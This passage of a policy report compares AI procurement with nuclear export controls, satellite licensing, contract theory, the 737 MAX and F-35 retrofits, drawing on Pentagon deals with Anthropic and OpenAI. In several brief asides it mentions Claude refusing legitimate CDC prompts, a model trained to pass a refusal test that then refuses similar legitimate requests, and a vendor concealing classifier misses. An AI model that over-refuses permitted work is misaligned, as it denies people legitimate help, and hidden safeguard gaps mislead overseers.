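Conditions that a buyer must accept before delivery seem to have had more effect on India. The Wisconsin Project reports that in the early 1980s India left a finished reactor in Madras idle for two years, because importing the heavy water to run it would have meant restricting the reactor to peaceful use. India did not accept the safeguard, but its refusal delayed its use of the reactor.

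This works only if suppliers ask for similar terms. The United States created the Nuclear Suppliers Group in direct response to India's 1974 nuclear test, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Nuclear Cooperation with India* (2009), and worked to convince other countries to restrict exports too. AI companies are in a weaker position. OpenAI announced its own Pentagon agreement a day after Anthropic refused the department's terms.

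### Satellite limits in metres

Congress passed the law behind the US licensing system for private imaging satellites in 1992, when none existed. Under the rules, nobody under US jurisdiction could operate one without a licence from the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), part of the Department of Commerce (Code of Federal Regulations, 2014). The rules encouraged American companies to outdo their foreign rivals, but the government could restrict what they collected or distributed because an adversary might want the images (Code of Federal Regulations, 2017). Under "shutter control", officials can order operators to stop imaging an area, or distributing images of it, for a time.

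Many of the limits concern resolution, which for ordinary images is roughly the width of ground one pixel covers. At 2 metres, a parked car fills about two pixels, so an analyst can see that something is there. At 0.4 metres, the same car fills about 50 pixels and is much easier to recognise.

| Date | Limit on US operators |
|---|---|
| 1990s to July 2020 | Images of Israel no finer than 2 metres |
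| Until 2014 | Ordinary images no finer than 0.5 metres |
| 2014 | Ordinary images no finer than 0.25 metres |
| Until 2020 | Radar images no finer than 0.5 metres |
| July 2020 | A new rule ties most limits to what competitors can already produce; the limit for Israel becomes 0.4 metres |
| July 2023 | NOAA removes 39 temporary limits, including those on the main type of radar satellite |

The 2014 change came when the American satellite WorldView-3 was about to launch. The satellite could take images at a resolution of 0.31 metres, according to *Free for All NOAA Restrictions Lifted*, a blog post by Apollo Mapping, which sells satellite images. The new limit of 0.25 metres was finer than that, so it did not restrict WorldView-3.

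The special limit for Israel comes from a 1996 law, the Kyl-Bingaman Amendment. It lets American companies sell images of Israel only if they are no more detailed than those "available from commercial sources". This phrase could have caused as much trouble as "peaceful", but the government gave it a working definition. Officials determine what resolution is "readily and consistently available in sufficient quantities from non-U.S. sources", then use it to set a numerical limit in the licences.

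The Department of Commerce's *Notice of Findings Regarding Commercial Availability of Non-U.S. Satellite Imagery* (2020) shows how the process works. The department examined sample images from foreign sellers, confirmed that the advertised resolution was accurate, and found that several sources sold images at 0.4 metres. A few companies offered or planned finer images, but not consistently enough to count. The department therefore set the limit at 0.4 metres and invited the public to send evidence if finer images became available.

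The process can also be slow. The Department of Commerce (2018) had kept the limit at 2 metres in its previous review, only 21 months earlier, when the figure was already more than two decades old, SpaceNews reports. A fivefold change in one step suggests that the official limit had fallen behind the market.

### Why the satellite limits held, and why they ended

It clearly helped that the limits were measurable. A licence holder and an official who disagree about an image can measure its resolution without asking what the operator intended. But the government still gave up the limit on radar images, which was just as measurable. By 2020 that limit no longer kept finer images off the market, since American companies could not sell radar images finer than 0.5 metres but some foreign competitors were selling them at 0.24 metres.

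The licence better explains why companies obeyed. An American operator could not do business without one, and the government could tighten or suspend it after launch without renegotiating a contract. Canada had no such power over CIRUS. The United States could legally stop fuel exports to Tarapur, but India, as a sovereign country, could find another supplier, whereas an American satellite company could not escape US law without moving abroad.

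It is less clear how often the government used its strongest power, shutter control. PolicyRisk (2026), an online guide to regulations, says officials have rarely invoked it, though the guide misdescribes other parts of the rules. If the claim is right, the record mainly shows that companies accepted the power in their licences, not how well it works in an emergency.

How long the limits were worth keeping depended on foreign competition. In *Licensing of Private Remote Sensing Space Systems* (2020), NOAA says its restrictions largely protected national security at first, because American companies were often the only source of satellite images. By 2020, more than 40 other countries had imaging satellites. NOAA thought strict limits had arguably driven some operators overseas and may have encouraged the competition that made those limits ineffective.

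NOAA had first proposed to sort satellites by a fixed list of technical criteria. Companies objected that the list was too rigid and would put almost every commercial satellite in the high-risk group. The final rule sorts them by what other sellers can already produce:

- If foreign satellites can produce substantially the same images, the operator gets only the minimum conditions and is exempt from shutter control.
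- If only other American satellites can do so, the operator must obey shutter control, because an order to American companies would still keep the images off the market.
- If nobody else can do so, the government may add temporary conditions for a year, with two possible one-year extensions. Beyond that, only the secretary of defense or the secretary of state can ask for more time.

These expiry dates had an effect. The first temporary conditions expired on 19 July 2023, according to Breaking Defense, and NOAA also reduced some worldwide imaging restrictions to less than 1 percent of the Earth's surface. The radar company Umbra now offers images at 0.16 metres (Breaking Defense, 2023), which is finer than the foreign images that had worried NOAA three years earlier.

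The licence therefore seems to have mattered most for compliance, and measurable limits made compliance easy to check. Neither could preserve the benefit once customers could buy the same images elsewhere. The limit for Israel shows this most clearly, because the law requires the government to loosen it as foreign images improve. It was meant only to stop American companies from being the first to sell detailed images of Israel, not to keep those images off the market permanently.

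### How far the comparison with AI goes

Reactors and satellites are few and hard to hide. In 2020 NOAA had 73 active satellite licences, held by 51 organisations, so a small office could know every operator. A single AI model may answer millions of requests, and most leave no trace that an outsider can see. But even for reactors, visibility wasn't enough. Everyone knew where the CIRUS reactor was, yet the Canadian regulator feared that a few kilograms of plutonium could go missing.

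Resolution is also easier to measure than a model's behaviour. It is a physical property, so two competent testers should get nearly the same answer. A miss rate depends on which requests the testers choose. Even if a contract set a maximum rate as firmly as a satellite licence sets a resolution limit, the parties could still argue over whether the test was fair.

Physical systems change slowly too. An operator has to build and launch a new satellite to get a much sharper camera, which gives regulators years of warning, while a software company can replace an AI model in days. NOAA's temporary conditions of one to three years would be short for a satellite but could outlast several generations of a model.

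A supplier's control also depends on how it delivers the technology. Once the military had deployed Claude, Anthropic had about as little control over it as Canada had over CIRUS. OpenAI keeps control of its safety stack, so it is more like the supplier of Tarapur's fuel in that it has something to withhold. But withholding it could provoke a dispute over what OpenAI promised and send the customer to a rival.

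The satellite comparison is weakest on who restrains whom. NOAA limited private companies to protect government secrets, and could enforce those limits by law. In the Pentagon's AI agreements, the main usage restrictions apply to the government itself, and a private vendor wants them kept. A licensing system might suit AI companies that sell to the public or to foreign buyers, but it would do much less to restrain a military customer whose own government issues the licences.

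## Why do buyers and sellers commit first, and when is that reasonable?

Nobody can foresee every situation a contract will have to cover, and describing even the foreseeable ones takes time and money. Economists call a contract that leaves some situations open an incomplete contract. Oliver Hart, who won a Nobel prize partly for his work on such contracts, says in his prize lecture, *Incomplete Contracts and Control* (2017), that the critical question is "who has the right to decide about the missing things?"

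Hart gives the example of a power plant next to a coal mine. The plant signs a long-term contract for pure coal, but coal has many possible impurities and neither side knows which will matter. Ten years later, ash turns out to be the problem. High-ash coal is cheaper to mine but more expensive to burn, and the contract lets the mine supply it. The plant can offer to pay for cleaner coal, but bringing coal from elsewhere would cost so much that the mine can ask a high price, a problem economists call hold-up.

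*The Costs and Benefits of Ownership* (Grossman and Hart) distinguishes the specific rights that a contract lists from the residual rights that cover everything else. *Incomplete Contracts And Renegotiation* (Hart and Moore, 1988) adds that parties may be unable to describe a situation precisely enough for a court to verify later that it occurred. The word "intentionally" in OpenAI's surveillance ban creates this problem because a court may be unable to verify intent.

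Much of the Pentagon's dispute with its AI suppliers is about residual rights. An "any lawful use" clause gives these rights to the government, but OpenAI's discretion over its safety stack gives some of them to the company. So if the stack blocks a lawful request, both could claim the right to decide what happens.

Residual rights can also change hands during a contract. Hart cites a study of venture capital deals, in which investors often gain control if a start-up's earnings or net worth fall below an agreed figure. An AI contract could similarly leave the vendor in charge of its classifiers while their miss rate stays below a limit, and give the buyer a say once it exceeds that limit. Both sides would need to be able to check the miss rate.

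### The price of a missing safeguard

Suppose a safeguard costs a vendor 10 to provide and is worth 30 to the buyer. Before the buyer awards the contract, several vendors are competing, so none can charge much more than 10 for the safeguard.

If the buyer signs without the safeguard and asks for it later, it has two alternatives to paying the vendor's price. It can do without the safeguard, which is worth 30 to it, or switch to a rival that charges 10 for it. If switching costs 25, the rival's safeguard would cost 35 in total, so the buyer would rather do without, and the vendor can charge up to 30. If switching costs 5, the total is 15, so the vendor can charge only up to 15. The vendor can therefore charge up to 10 plus the switching cost, or 30, whichever is lower.

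These are upper limits. If the two sides split the gain evenly, the buyer pays 20 in the first case and 12.50 in the second. The buyer gets the safeguard in both cases, because any price between 10 and 30 leaves both sides better off than no deal.

In Hart's theory, too, the later bargaining goes smoothly. The damage occurs earlier, because a buyer that expects hold-up avoids depending on one supplier. For example, the power plant might be built midway between several mines, even though its coal would then cost more to transport. The Pentagon's four prototype agreements in 2025 offered some protection against depending on one supplier, although commanders still came to rely heavily on Claude.

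Real bargaining may go less smoothly, particularly if the vendor knows much more than the buyer about how often a safeguard fails. The people a safeguard protects may also have no part in the negotiation. If a limit on surveillance is worth 30 to the public but only 5 to the agency buying the system, the agency will not willingly pay 10 for it, before or after signing. Specifying safeguards early does little to solve this problem unless someone else, such as the vendor or Congress, insists on the limit.

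The positions reverse when a vendor depends on a powerful customer. Suppose a safeguard is worth 30 to the vendor, for the sake of its reputation and staff, and costs the customer 10 in blocked requests. The customer threatens to leave unless the vendor removes it. If losing the customer would cost the vendor 20, refusing is better for the vendor. But if the vendor has hired people and built systems for this customer, the loss might be 50, and giving in is better. A discount of between 10 and 30 would let the vendor keep the safeguard and leave both sides better off, but a customer that objects to the safeguard on principle may not want a discount.

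The threat also has to be credible. The Pentagon's threat to drop Claude was weaker while the Pentagon had no replacement, and the American threat to cut off Tarapur's fuel became weaker once France was willing to supply it.

### Why complex purchases stay loosely specified

Hold-up is a reason to write more into a contract, but writing more is expensive. *Incentives versus Transaction Costs* (Bajari and Tadelis, 2001) models this choice using facts from private construction, where buyers can pay for detailed plans before work starts or for changes afterwards.

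Bajari, McMillan and Tadelis (2003), in *Auctions Versus Negotiations in Procurement*, set out a simpler version. The buyer chooses how complete to make the plans, measured by τ, the probability that they cover whatever happens. Planning costs rise with τ and with the project's complexity, T, and making the plans slightly more complete costs more on a complex project than on a simple one.

As an invented example, suppose planning costs Tτ²/2, where τ is the share of the plans that is complete and T is higher for more complex projects. Suppose also that a gap in the plans costs the buyer L. The buyer minimises Tτ²/2 + (1 − τ)L by choosing τ = L/T, as long as that is no more than 1. If L is 8, the best plans are 80 percent complete for a simple project with T = 10 but only 20 percent complete for a complex one with T = 40.

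The buyer also chooses how to pay. Under a fixed price, the contractor has a strong reason to keep costs down, but the parties have to haggle over every change. Under a cost-plus contract, the buyer reimburses the contractor's costs and pays a fee on top, which weakens the incentive to save but makes changes easier. In the model, fixed prices therefore suit simple projects and cost-plus contracts suit complex ones. In an earlier version of the paper, Bajari and Tadelis (1999) also favoured cost-plus contracts when finishing quickly is more valuable.

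Private buyers of buildings behave roughly as the model predicts. Bajari and colleagues found that private buyers in Northern California negotiated 44 percent of their non-residential building contracts between 1995 and 2000 and used open competitive bidding for 18 percent. They were more likely to negotiate complicated projects. Public buyers used competitive bidding for 97 percent of their contracts, which probably wastes money on complex work. Buyers learn little beyond a price from a sealed bid, but when they negotiate they can use the contractor's knowledge to improve the plans.

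Changing a contract later is still costly. *Bidding for Incomplete Contracts* (Bajari, Houghton and Tadelis, 2014) estimates that adapting highway paving contracts after the award costs 7.5 to 14 percent of the winning bid.

For a guardrail, L must also include any harm that occurs before someone fills the gap. If this raises L from 8 to 30, the best plans for the complex project go from 20 percent complete to 75 percent. The model can therefore justify leaving an AI system's features unspecified, but it gives much less support for doing the same with limits whose failure would do serious harm.

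A loosely specified contract can still include a procedure for settling what is missing. Under many construction contracts, if the buyer and the contractor can't agree on a change, the architect can order it and propose how to adjust the price. Bajari and colleagues warn that this power is expensive to use and tends to spoil the working relationship, but it stops the contractor from blocking a change to get the price they want.

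AI models are an extreme case of complexity. *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025) explains that a complete contract for a language model would have to specify the best behaviour for every possible input. That is infeasible because real applications involve too many situations and human values are hard to translate into the reward function that scores a model's answers. However, this argument is about a model's entire objective, so the parties can still agree to measure something narrower, such as how often the model answers requests to track Americans.

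### How often deals reopen

The fullest data on what happens after loosely specified deals come from Latin America and the Caribbean, where governments gave private companies concessions, which are rights to run services such as water or toll roads for a fixed period. Guasch (2004), in *Granting and Renegotiating Infrastructure Concessions*, collected data on 942 concessions awarded between the mid-1980s and 2000. He counted a renegotiation only if the parties made a significant change the contract had not provided for.

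| Concessions | Share renegotiated |
|---|---|
| All | 30% |
| Water and sanitation | 74% |
| Transport | 55% |
| Energy | 10% |
| Telecommunications | 1% |
| No regulator in place | 61% |
| Regulator in place | 17% |
| Contract sets investment requirements | 70% |
| Contract sets performance indicators | 18% |
| Awarded by competitive bidding, excluding telecommunications | 46% |
| Awarded by direct negotiation, excluding telecommunications | 8% |

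Renegotiation took place an average of 2.2 years after the award, and within four years in 85 percent of cases, although the concessions were meant to run for 15 to 30 years. The operator asked for it in 61 percent of cases, the government in 26 percent, and both jointly in the rest. The outcome usually favoured the operator. Of the renegotiated contracts, 62 percent ended with higher charges for users and 69 percent with delays to promised investment.

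The differences between sectors fit the bargaining example. A government that had a dispute with a telephone or power company could often turn to another, but had few alternatives to a water company. Guasch gives much the same explanation.

The figures on regulators come closest here to comparing commitments made before and after the rules were ready. Many presidents had a single term of about five years to finish their programmes, so they awarded concessions quickly and the regulations often lagged behind. The gap between 61 and 17 percent probably overstates the effect, since places and sectors with a regulator may have differed in other ways. But Guasch also analysed the various influences statistically, and the results broadly matched the theory that better enforcement leads to fewer renegotiations.

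The distinction between investment requirements, which set what a company must spend or build, and performance indicators, which set what it must achieve, also matters for guardrails. OpenAI's published promises of classifiers and engineers are closer to investment requirements, while a maximum miss rate would be a performance indicator.

Guasch suggests that operators who negotiated directly had less reason to reopen their deals because they had obtained generous terms at the start, so the last two rows don't show that buyers should avoid competition. But competition can still cause problems when contracts are incomplete. *Competition under Incomplete Contracts and the Design of Procurement Policies* finds that advertising US defence contracts to more bidders lowered prices but led to worse delays and cost overruns.

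*Procurement with unforeseen contingencies* (2018) describes a bidder that spots a flaw in the buyer's plans and has a reason to hide it, bid low, and charge for the repair once it is the only supplier. An AI vendor that knew its classifiers missed certain requests might stay silent for the same reason. Competition can keep a safeguard's price low only if the buyer knows to ask for it.

The concession data support the general point that deals often reopen soon after signing, and that whoever is hard to replace then tends to do well. They don't give a renegotiation rate for AI contracts. The concessions were mostly reopened over charges and investment, not safeguards, and they were meant to last for decades, while OpenAI's prototype agreement was for one or two years. Renegotiation also doesn't always mean that a contract failed. Guasch expects some of it to be useful, though he thinks the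 rate he found is too high to be explained that way. OpenAI's amendment of 2 March, for example, improved its surveillance terms.

### The case for committing first

Hart's coal contract also shows what can go wrong with an early specification. Even if the plant's engineers had spent months negotiating a strict sulphur limit, the ash would still have surprised them. The mine might even have met the limit by switching to coal with more ash. Likewise, an AI vendor could train a model to refuse the forbidden requests in an agreed test and, in doing so, make it refuse legitimate requests that look similar.

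Some needs become clear only once a system is in use. Staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention probably could not have listed in advance the legitimate prompts that Claude would refuse. A vendor that has never seen classified work also cannot easily predict what analysts will ask.

Using a prototype can help the parties write the specification. Suppose 50 analysts use a system for three months on real but low-stakes work, and evaluators review the logs. By the end, the parties have thousands of genuine requests to base a test on, an estimate of the false-block rate, and a list of cases they disagree about, none of which they would have had when they signed.

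Delay also has a cost. In the bargaining example, suppose that specifying the safeguard first would delay a system worth 2 a month by three months, a loss of 6. Signing first could raise the safeguard's price by up to 5 if the switching cost is 5, or by up to 20 if it is 25. On price alone, signing first makes sense for a buyer that can switch cheaply but is a serious risk for one that can't. The buyer must also count the harm it expects while the safeguard is missing. If the switching cost is 5 and the vendor raises the price by the full 5, waiting is better when the expected harm is more than 1.

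Hegseth asserted in a January 2026 memo that moving too slowly was the greater risk. That may be true of some military uses, but it depends on how long it would take to specify the safeguards and what could go wrong in the meantime. The answer will differ between a tool that drafts memos and one that selects targets.

### When it is reasonable

Committing first is easiest to defend when four conditions hold:

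- The first deployment is small, so that failures do little harm and few people come to depend on the system.
- The buyer can reverse what it does with the system.
- The contract sets a date by which the parties must agree on the guardrail specification.
- Nobody expands the deployment until they have agreed on it.

Even a small project can involve an irreversible step, such as the Royal Free's disclosure of patients' records to test a single app. A trial is easier to reverse if the data stay on the buyer's own systems, staff keep their old way of working, and a person checks each answer before anyone acts on it.

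The Pentagon already has a similar rule for urgent purchases. *Subpart 217.74* of its acquisition rules, the DFARS, covers contracts under which work starts before the parties have agreed on the terms, specifications or price. Officials may use one only if they can't negotiate a full contract in time and the government needs the work to begin immediately. The contract must include a maximum price and a schedule for agreeing on everything else, normally within 180 days after the contractor submits an adequate proposal. Until the parties agree, the government may commit at most half of the maximum price, or three-quarters if the contractor submits the proposal early enough. A senior official must approve any expansion of the work in the meantime.

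Officials often miss the deadline. In 2007 GAO found that the Pentagon had missed it for 60 percent of 77 such contracts, and in 2010 GAO found that only about half had met it. The Pentagon's inspector general counted 53 late contracts worth $4.8 billion in 2020, and in 2025 found that 12 of 18 Army contracts were late.

The 2007 review found that officials tended to commit the full 50 percent at the start, which left contractors little reason to hurry. In the Army's case, officials set unrealistic schedules and changed their requirements after the award. They could have withheld payments from contractors whose proposals were late, but decided that waiting was in the government's interest. GAO's *Delays in Definitizing Letter Contracts Can Be Costly to the Government* (1979) had already pointed out that waiting weakens the buyer's position, because the contractor keeps running up costs that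 the final price must cover.

A deadline for specifying safeguards would probably slip too, unless missing it had consequences for the late party. A spending limit alone would do little to restrain expansion. OpenAI's prototype contract began so far below its ceiling that use could have grown enormously before spending reached half of it. A limit on the number of users, offices or types of use would work better.

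Which side gains from delay also matters. The vendor may stall if the Pentagon wants a lower false-block rate. But if the vendor wants a limit on surveillance, the Pentagon can stall and keep using the system, so a freeze on expansion puts pressure on the Pentagon to agree. DFARS also lets officials eventually impose missing terms on the contractor. That protects the buyer from hold-up, but it wouldn't help the two sides agree on a limit that binds the buyer.

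No clause fully solves this problem. Hart and Moore concluded that a built-in procedure for revising a contract has severe limits, because the parties can always scrap the contract and negotiate a new one. A promise to agree on safeguards by day 180 is therefore only as strong as each side's ability to walk away if they miss the deadline.

OpenAI's 2025 prototype agreement met the first condition, at least financially, but no published term set a date for specifying safeguards or required them to be specified before the move to classified networks.

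## What does it cost to add safeguards to equipment already sold?

Signing before the safeguards are specified is easier to defend if the parties can add a missing safeguard cheaply later. Recorded late changes to airliners, fighter jets and ordinary software have cost anywhere from a few minutes of a programmer's time to billions of dollars. The price of a retrofit is a poor guide to how well it works, so cost and effectiveness need separate evidence.

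### How a sales promise shaped the Boeing 737 MAX

The 737 MAX is an update of an airliner that first flew passengers in the 1960s. Boeing designed it to compete with Airbus's new A320neo, and wanted pilots of the previous 737 to be able to switch to it without simulator training, which would save airlines money.

In December 2011, more than five years before US regulators certified the MAX, Boeing agreed in a contract with Southwest Airlines to pay if it missed this goal. The House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) says that Boeing would have had to discount each aircraft by at least $1 million if the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) required simulator training. The committee also describes the clause more broadly, as requiring Boeing to pay if, for any reason, Southwest's pilots could not fly both models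 interchangeably, and to reimburse some extra training costs. Southwest had 200 firm orders and options on 191 more, so Boeing stood to lose between $200 million and nearly $400 million.

Avoiding simulator training became a "design objective", according to the 737 MAX's chief project engineer. Boeing had promised to limit this safeguard before its engineers finished the systems pilots might need to learn about.

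One of those systems was MCAS, software that automatically pushes the aircraft's nose down in certain conditions. Boeing added it because the MAX's larger engines and their position made the aircraft less stable in some situations. Early in the programme, Boeing recognised that MCAS could put the training goal at risk. According to the minutes of a June 2013 meeting, there might be "a greater certification and training impact" if staff emphasised MCAS as a new function, so they planned to describe it as an addition to an existing system.

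Boeing already had evidence that pilots might struggle with MCAS. In a simulator test in November 2012, one of its test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly, and found the result "catastrophic". Federal guidance assumes that pilots respond within four seconds. The committee found no evidence that Boeing told the FAA, airlines or pilots about this test.

In March 2016, Boeing gave MCAS more power to move the aircraft's tail at low speeds, to meet FAA requirements for handling near a stall. Hours after managers approved the change, Boeing asked the FAA to let it remove MCAS from the flight crew manual. The FAA officials who agreed did not know about the redesign. The committee could not establish whether Boeing had coordinated the two steps. That August, the FAA provisionally approved computer-based training, which it estimated would take about two hours.

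The training goal was also part of the reason managers rejected at least one other safety feature. In 2013, an engineer proposed a synthetic airspeed indicator, which calculates the aircraft's speed so that pilots can compare it with the measured speed. Managers rejected it because of its cost and because it might have led the FAA to require simulator training.

MCAS took its readings from only one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors, which measure the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. On 29 October 2018, a faulty sensor triggered MCAS more than 20 times on a Lion Air flight, which crashed, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019, false readings triggered it four times on an Ethiopian Airlines flight, which also crashed, killing 157 people.

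The Southwest clause was one of several causes. Boeing also marketed the lack of simulator training to other airlines, and Lion Air's replacement sensor was miscalibrated by 21 degrees. But the clause gave Boeing a financial reason to play down MCAS before anyone knew how much training pilots would need. An AI vendor that promised "minimal refusal rates" before testing its model would have a similar reason to play down the need for safeguards.

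### What Boeing disputed

Boeing and the FAA maintained that the certification had complied with the rules. In response, the committee mostly faulted the rules, arguing that a system was flawed if a compliant aircraft could crash twice in five months. After the first crash, Boeing told the FAA that its reason for leaving MCAS out of the training manual was still "valid" and that MCAS did not affect flight safety.

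When the committee published its findings, Boeing (2020) replied that it had cooperated fully and had already adopted many recommendations from reviews of the MAX. Two years later it paid $200 million to settle charges that it had misled investors about the aircraft's safety, without admitting or denying them (*Boeing pays $200 million to settle SEC charges over 737 Max*, Los Angeles Times, 2022).

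Democratic staff wrote the House report, and the committee's Republicans called it partisan (Levin, 2020, *Boeing crashes were the “horrific culmination” of multiple mistakes, House report says*). This is a reason to be cautious about the report's judgments of motive and blame, but less of a reason to doubt its sequence of events, which comes largely from Boeing's emails, minutes and test records.

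### Repairing the MAX

After the first crash, the FAA estimated that without a fix to MCAS, the fleet could have 15 more fatal crashes over its life, killing more than 2,900 people. It let the MAX keep flying while Boeing worked on new software, and the second crash happened before the software was ready.

Some of the delay was avoidable. In August 2017, Boeing told its software supplier that an alert did not work on most MAX aircraft. The alert was meant to tell pilots when the two angle-of-attack sensors disagreed. Boeing planned to fix it in 2020, alongside the launch of a later model, but sped up the work after the Lion Air crash. It sent the supplier revised requirements on 14 November 2018, and the FAA certified the update 15 weeks later.

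Boeing and the FAA did not consider this alert critical to safety, so they had some reason to give it a low priority. But Indonesian investigators found that the Lion Air crew lacked useful information without it. The quick repair suggests the original three-year delay was mostly a scheduling decision.

MCAS took much longer to fix. The FAA grounded the MAX on 13 March 2019, and the grounding lasted 20 months, until November 2020, although some people had expected a simple software update to return the plane to service quickly. Boeing said the redesign took more than 375,000 engineering and test hours, roughly a year's work for 200 people, and 1,300 test flights (Shepardson, 2020, *Boeing, FAA failures to blame for 737 MAX crashes*).

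The revised MCAS compares both sensors, activates only once each time they detect a high angle, and leaves pilots enough control to overcome it. The FAA also required simulator training, which Boeing had spent years trying to avoid. By September 2020 the crisis had cost Boeing billions of dollars, many times what it could have lost under the Southwest clause. Most of this probably came from the crashes and the grounded fleet, not from writing and testing software.

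The retrofit's comparison of two sensors directly addresses the fault that triggered MCAS in both crashes. It is harder to judge whether pilots would now respond well to an MCAS failure, because the Senate Commerce Committee found that Boeing had "inappropriately influenced" the FAA's simulator tests of pilots' reaction times during recertification.

### The 2022 dispute over cockpit alerts

The MAX also lacked a modern crew-alerting system, which displays faults and helps pilots decide which to deal with first. These systems have been common on new types of airliner since 1982, but the FAA had accepted Boeing's argument that adding one to the MAX would be impractical and expensive. The House committee thought such a system might have reduced the pilots' confusion in both crashes.

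In December 2020, Congress barred the FAA from certifying any more airliners without such a system, starting two years later. As the deadline approached, two other versions of the MAX, the 7 and the 10, were still uncertified. Boeing asked for more time, arguing that pilots who moved between versions of the 737 would be safer if the cockpits all worked the same way. Relatives of people killed in the crashes opposed an extension.

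In December 2022, Congress removed the deadline for the two versions but required other improvements, including an additional source of angle-of-attack data. Boeing must also make these improvements available for MAX aircraft already in service.

Boeing's argument had some merit, since a pilot who regularly switches between two alerting systems could confuse them in an emergency. But the same argument can be used to keep a safeguard out of a product indefinitely, because each aircraft sold without the modern system adds to the fleet that the next one has to match.

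### Fighter jets bought before testing was finished

The Pentagon started buying the F-35, a fighter jet built by Lockheed Martin, long before it had finished testing the design. When tests revealed faults, the company had to correct both the design and the aircraft it had already built. GAO's *Joint Strike Fighter* (2013) gives the programme office's forecasts of what this would cost.

| Annual contracts | Flight testing completed when the Pentagon placed the orders | US aircraft | Forecast retrofit cost | Average per aircraft |
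|---|---|---|---|---|
| First four (2007 to 2010) | 2 percent or less | 58 | About $900 million | $15.5 million |
| Next six (2011 to 2016) | 9 percent, rising to a planned 91 percent | 231 | About $827 million | About $3.6 million |

The average for the later aircraft, calculated from GAO's figures, is less than a quarter of the average for the first 58, as one would expect if testing removes faults from the design before the factory copies them. But the later figure is less certain, because much of the testing had not yet been done in 2013.

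Early forecasts of retrofit costs can be far too low. Nine months before the 2013 report, GAO had put the cost for the first four batches of F-35s at $373 million, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Retrofits to add $1.7 bln to cost of F-35*. A later Pentagon estimate for early F-35s was $1.69 billion. Drew reports that $500 million of this was for faults that officials expected but had not yet identified. The following year's estimate was $1.76 billion, according to Inside Defense.

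These sums are large, but the forecast in the table is only about 3 percent of the $57.8 billion that the Pentagon planned to spend on those 289 aircraft. Waiting would also have been expensive. Because the F-35 was late, the military faced a bill of almost $5 billion to keep 450 older fighters flying longer. Pentagon officials repeatedly told GAO that the risk of starting production early was acceptable.

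Their argument may have been reasonable if we count only the cost of retrofits. But GAO also blamed the overlap between testing and production for much of the poor cost and schedule performance on the first four contracts. Starting production early therefore caused some of the delay it was meant to avoid.

The retrofit figures also apply only if someone eventually pays for the work. Even when engineers know how to do a retrofit, it gives no protection if the owner decides it is too expensive. Vice Admiral Mat Winter, the head of the F-35 programme, considered leaving 108 early aircraft without the upgrades needed for full combat capability, because the work would have taken money from new production. POGO's *$21 Billion Worth of F-35 Concurrency Orphans?* calls such aircraft "concurrency orphans".

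How the parties split the cost of changes can affect how hard the manufacturer tries to limit it. Under the fifth production contract, the government and Lockheed Martin agreed to share equally the cost of known changes caused by the overlap. This gave Lockheed Martin a reason to limit such changes, but the government still paid half the cost of correcting products it had bought.

In 2022, GAO warned that the Pentagon was raising the risk of expensive retrofits by still buying up to 152 jets a year before their testing was complete, according to Defense One (2022). Technology Refresh 3, a package of new computers and software, then fell behind schedule. By April 2024, newly built jets were going straight into storage because the package was not ready, Air & Space Forces Magazine reports.

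The Pentagon later accepted jets that had the new computers but not their full capability, according to AVweb's *F-35 Continues to Face Major Delays*. In 2025, GAO put the package's delay at three years. Halting deliveries kept unfinished jets from squadrons, but as jets accumulated in storage, the Pentagon had a stronger reason to accept less than it had ordered.

### A headset without a pass mark

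In several tests, US Army soldiers tried the Integrated Visual Augmentation System (IVAS), an augmented-reality combat headset that Microsoft developed. The DoD Inspector General's *Audit of the Army's Integrated Visual Augmentation System* (2022) found that officials had surveyed the soldiers and used their answers to improve the headset, but had set no minimum level of user acceptance because Army policy did not require one.

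The inspector general warned that the Army could waste up to $21.88 billion if it bought a headset that soldiers did not accept. The Army called this claim "inflammatory" and unrealistic, according to FedScoop's *Army’s futuristic IVAS headset could be a waste of $22B*. The figure was an upper limit, not a forecast, and the Army could still stop buying if later tests went badly.

Janes reports that the Army postponed issuing the headset after some soldiers suffered headaches and nausea and could not complete essential combat tasks. In 2025, the defence technology company Anduril took over the programme from Microsoft, and the Army moved on to developing a successor.

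It is unclear whether a minimum score would have saved the headset, because the soldiers' complaints were obvious without one and the Army responded to them. But with a minimum score, officials would have had an agreed point at which to stop paying for improvements and a result to demand from Microsoft. The Pentagon's tests of new Claude models apparently lacked a similar minimum.

### Do late software fixes cost 100 times more?

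Software engineers often say that a fault costs up to 100 times more to fix late in a project than at the start. In *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?*, Menzies, Nichols and colleagues (2016) traced nearly all the citations they found for this claim to a 1981 book by the software engineer Barry Boehm or to related works. Boehm's data came from large systems built in the 1970s at companies such as IBM and Bell Labs. One later paper listed nine sources for the claim, but only Boehm's book used real project data, and several of the others were fictitious examples.

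Menzies and colleagues tested the claim on 171 software projects from 2006 to 2014. The developers had logged their working time to the minute and recorded when each fault entered the software and when someone removed it. To estimate how long a fix took, the researchers divided the time spent on a review or test by the number of faults it removed. This can exaggerate the time per fault in long tests that find few, so it should have made late fixes look more time-consuming than they were.

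Even so, the increases were small. A typical design fault took 11 minutes to fix in a design review and 14 in acceptance testing with users. A typical requirements fault took 13 minutes in a requirements review and 24 in system testing. The only statistically significant increase was for faults from the planning stage, which took 8 minutes to fix in a requirements review and 24 in tests of individual components.

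The study is better evidence against a hundredfold increase than against a modest one. Requirements faults that survived until programmers combined their code took 33 minutes to fix, two and a half times as long as those found in the first review. But fix times varied so much that this difference could be due to chance. The researchers also did not separate severe faults from trivial ones.

The sample has other limits. Every team used the same disciplined development method, and the typical project had six people and lasted about two months. The records also stop before delivery, so they contain no direct evidence about software that customers already use.

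Menzies and colleagues answer that the older studies had found steep increases even before delivery, including a fortyfold rise by acceptance testing, so the effect should have been visible in their own data. This is a good reply to anyone who treats the effect as a general law, but it doesn't establish what a fix costs a buyer after delivery. Engineers from Toshiba and IBM have reported ratios of 137 to 1 and 117 to 1 between fixes after delivery and early fixes on large projects, but they published no data that others could check.

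Both findings can be right because they concern different kinds of system. A small team that runs a website can correct its code and replace the only copy that matters. In a large system, hundreds of other decisions may depend on an early mistake. Menzies and colleagues give the example of an aircraft carrier, whose basic design may be too expensive to change late in the project. But engineers can still easily change the software for its radar displays if they have clearly defined how it connects to the rest of the ship.

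### What makes a retrofit expensive

Correcting the fault may be the smallest part of the work. The table compares the hours of work in two invented cases. In both, the correction takes 10 hours, which is all it would have taken if someone had found the fault at the start.

| Work | Website | Equipment in use |
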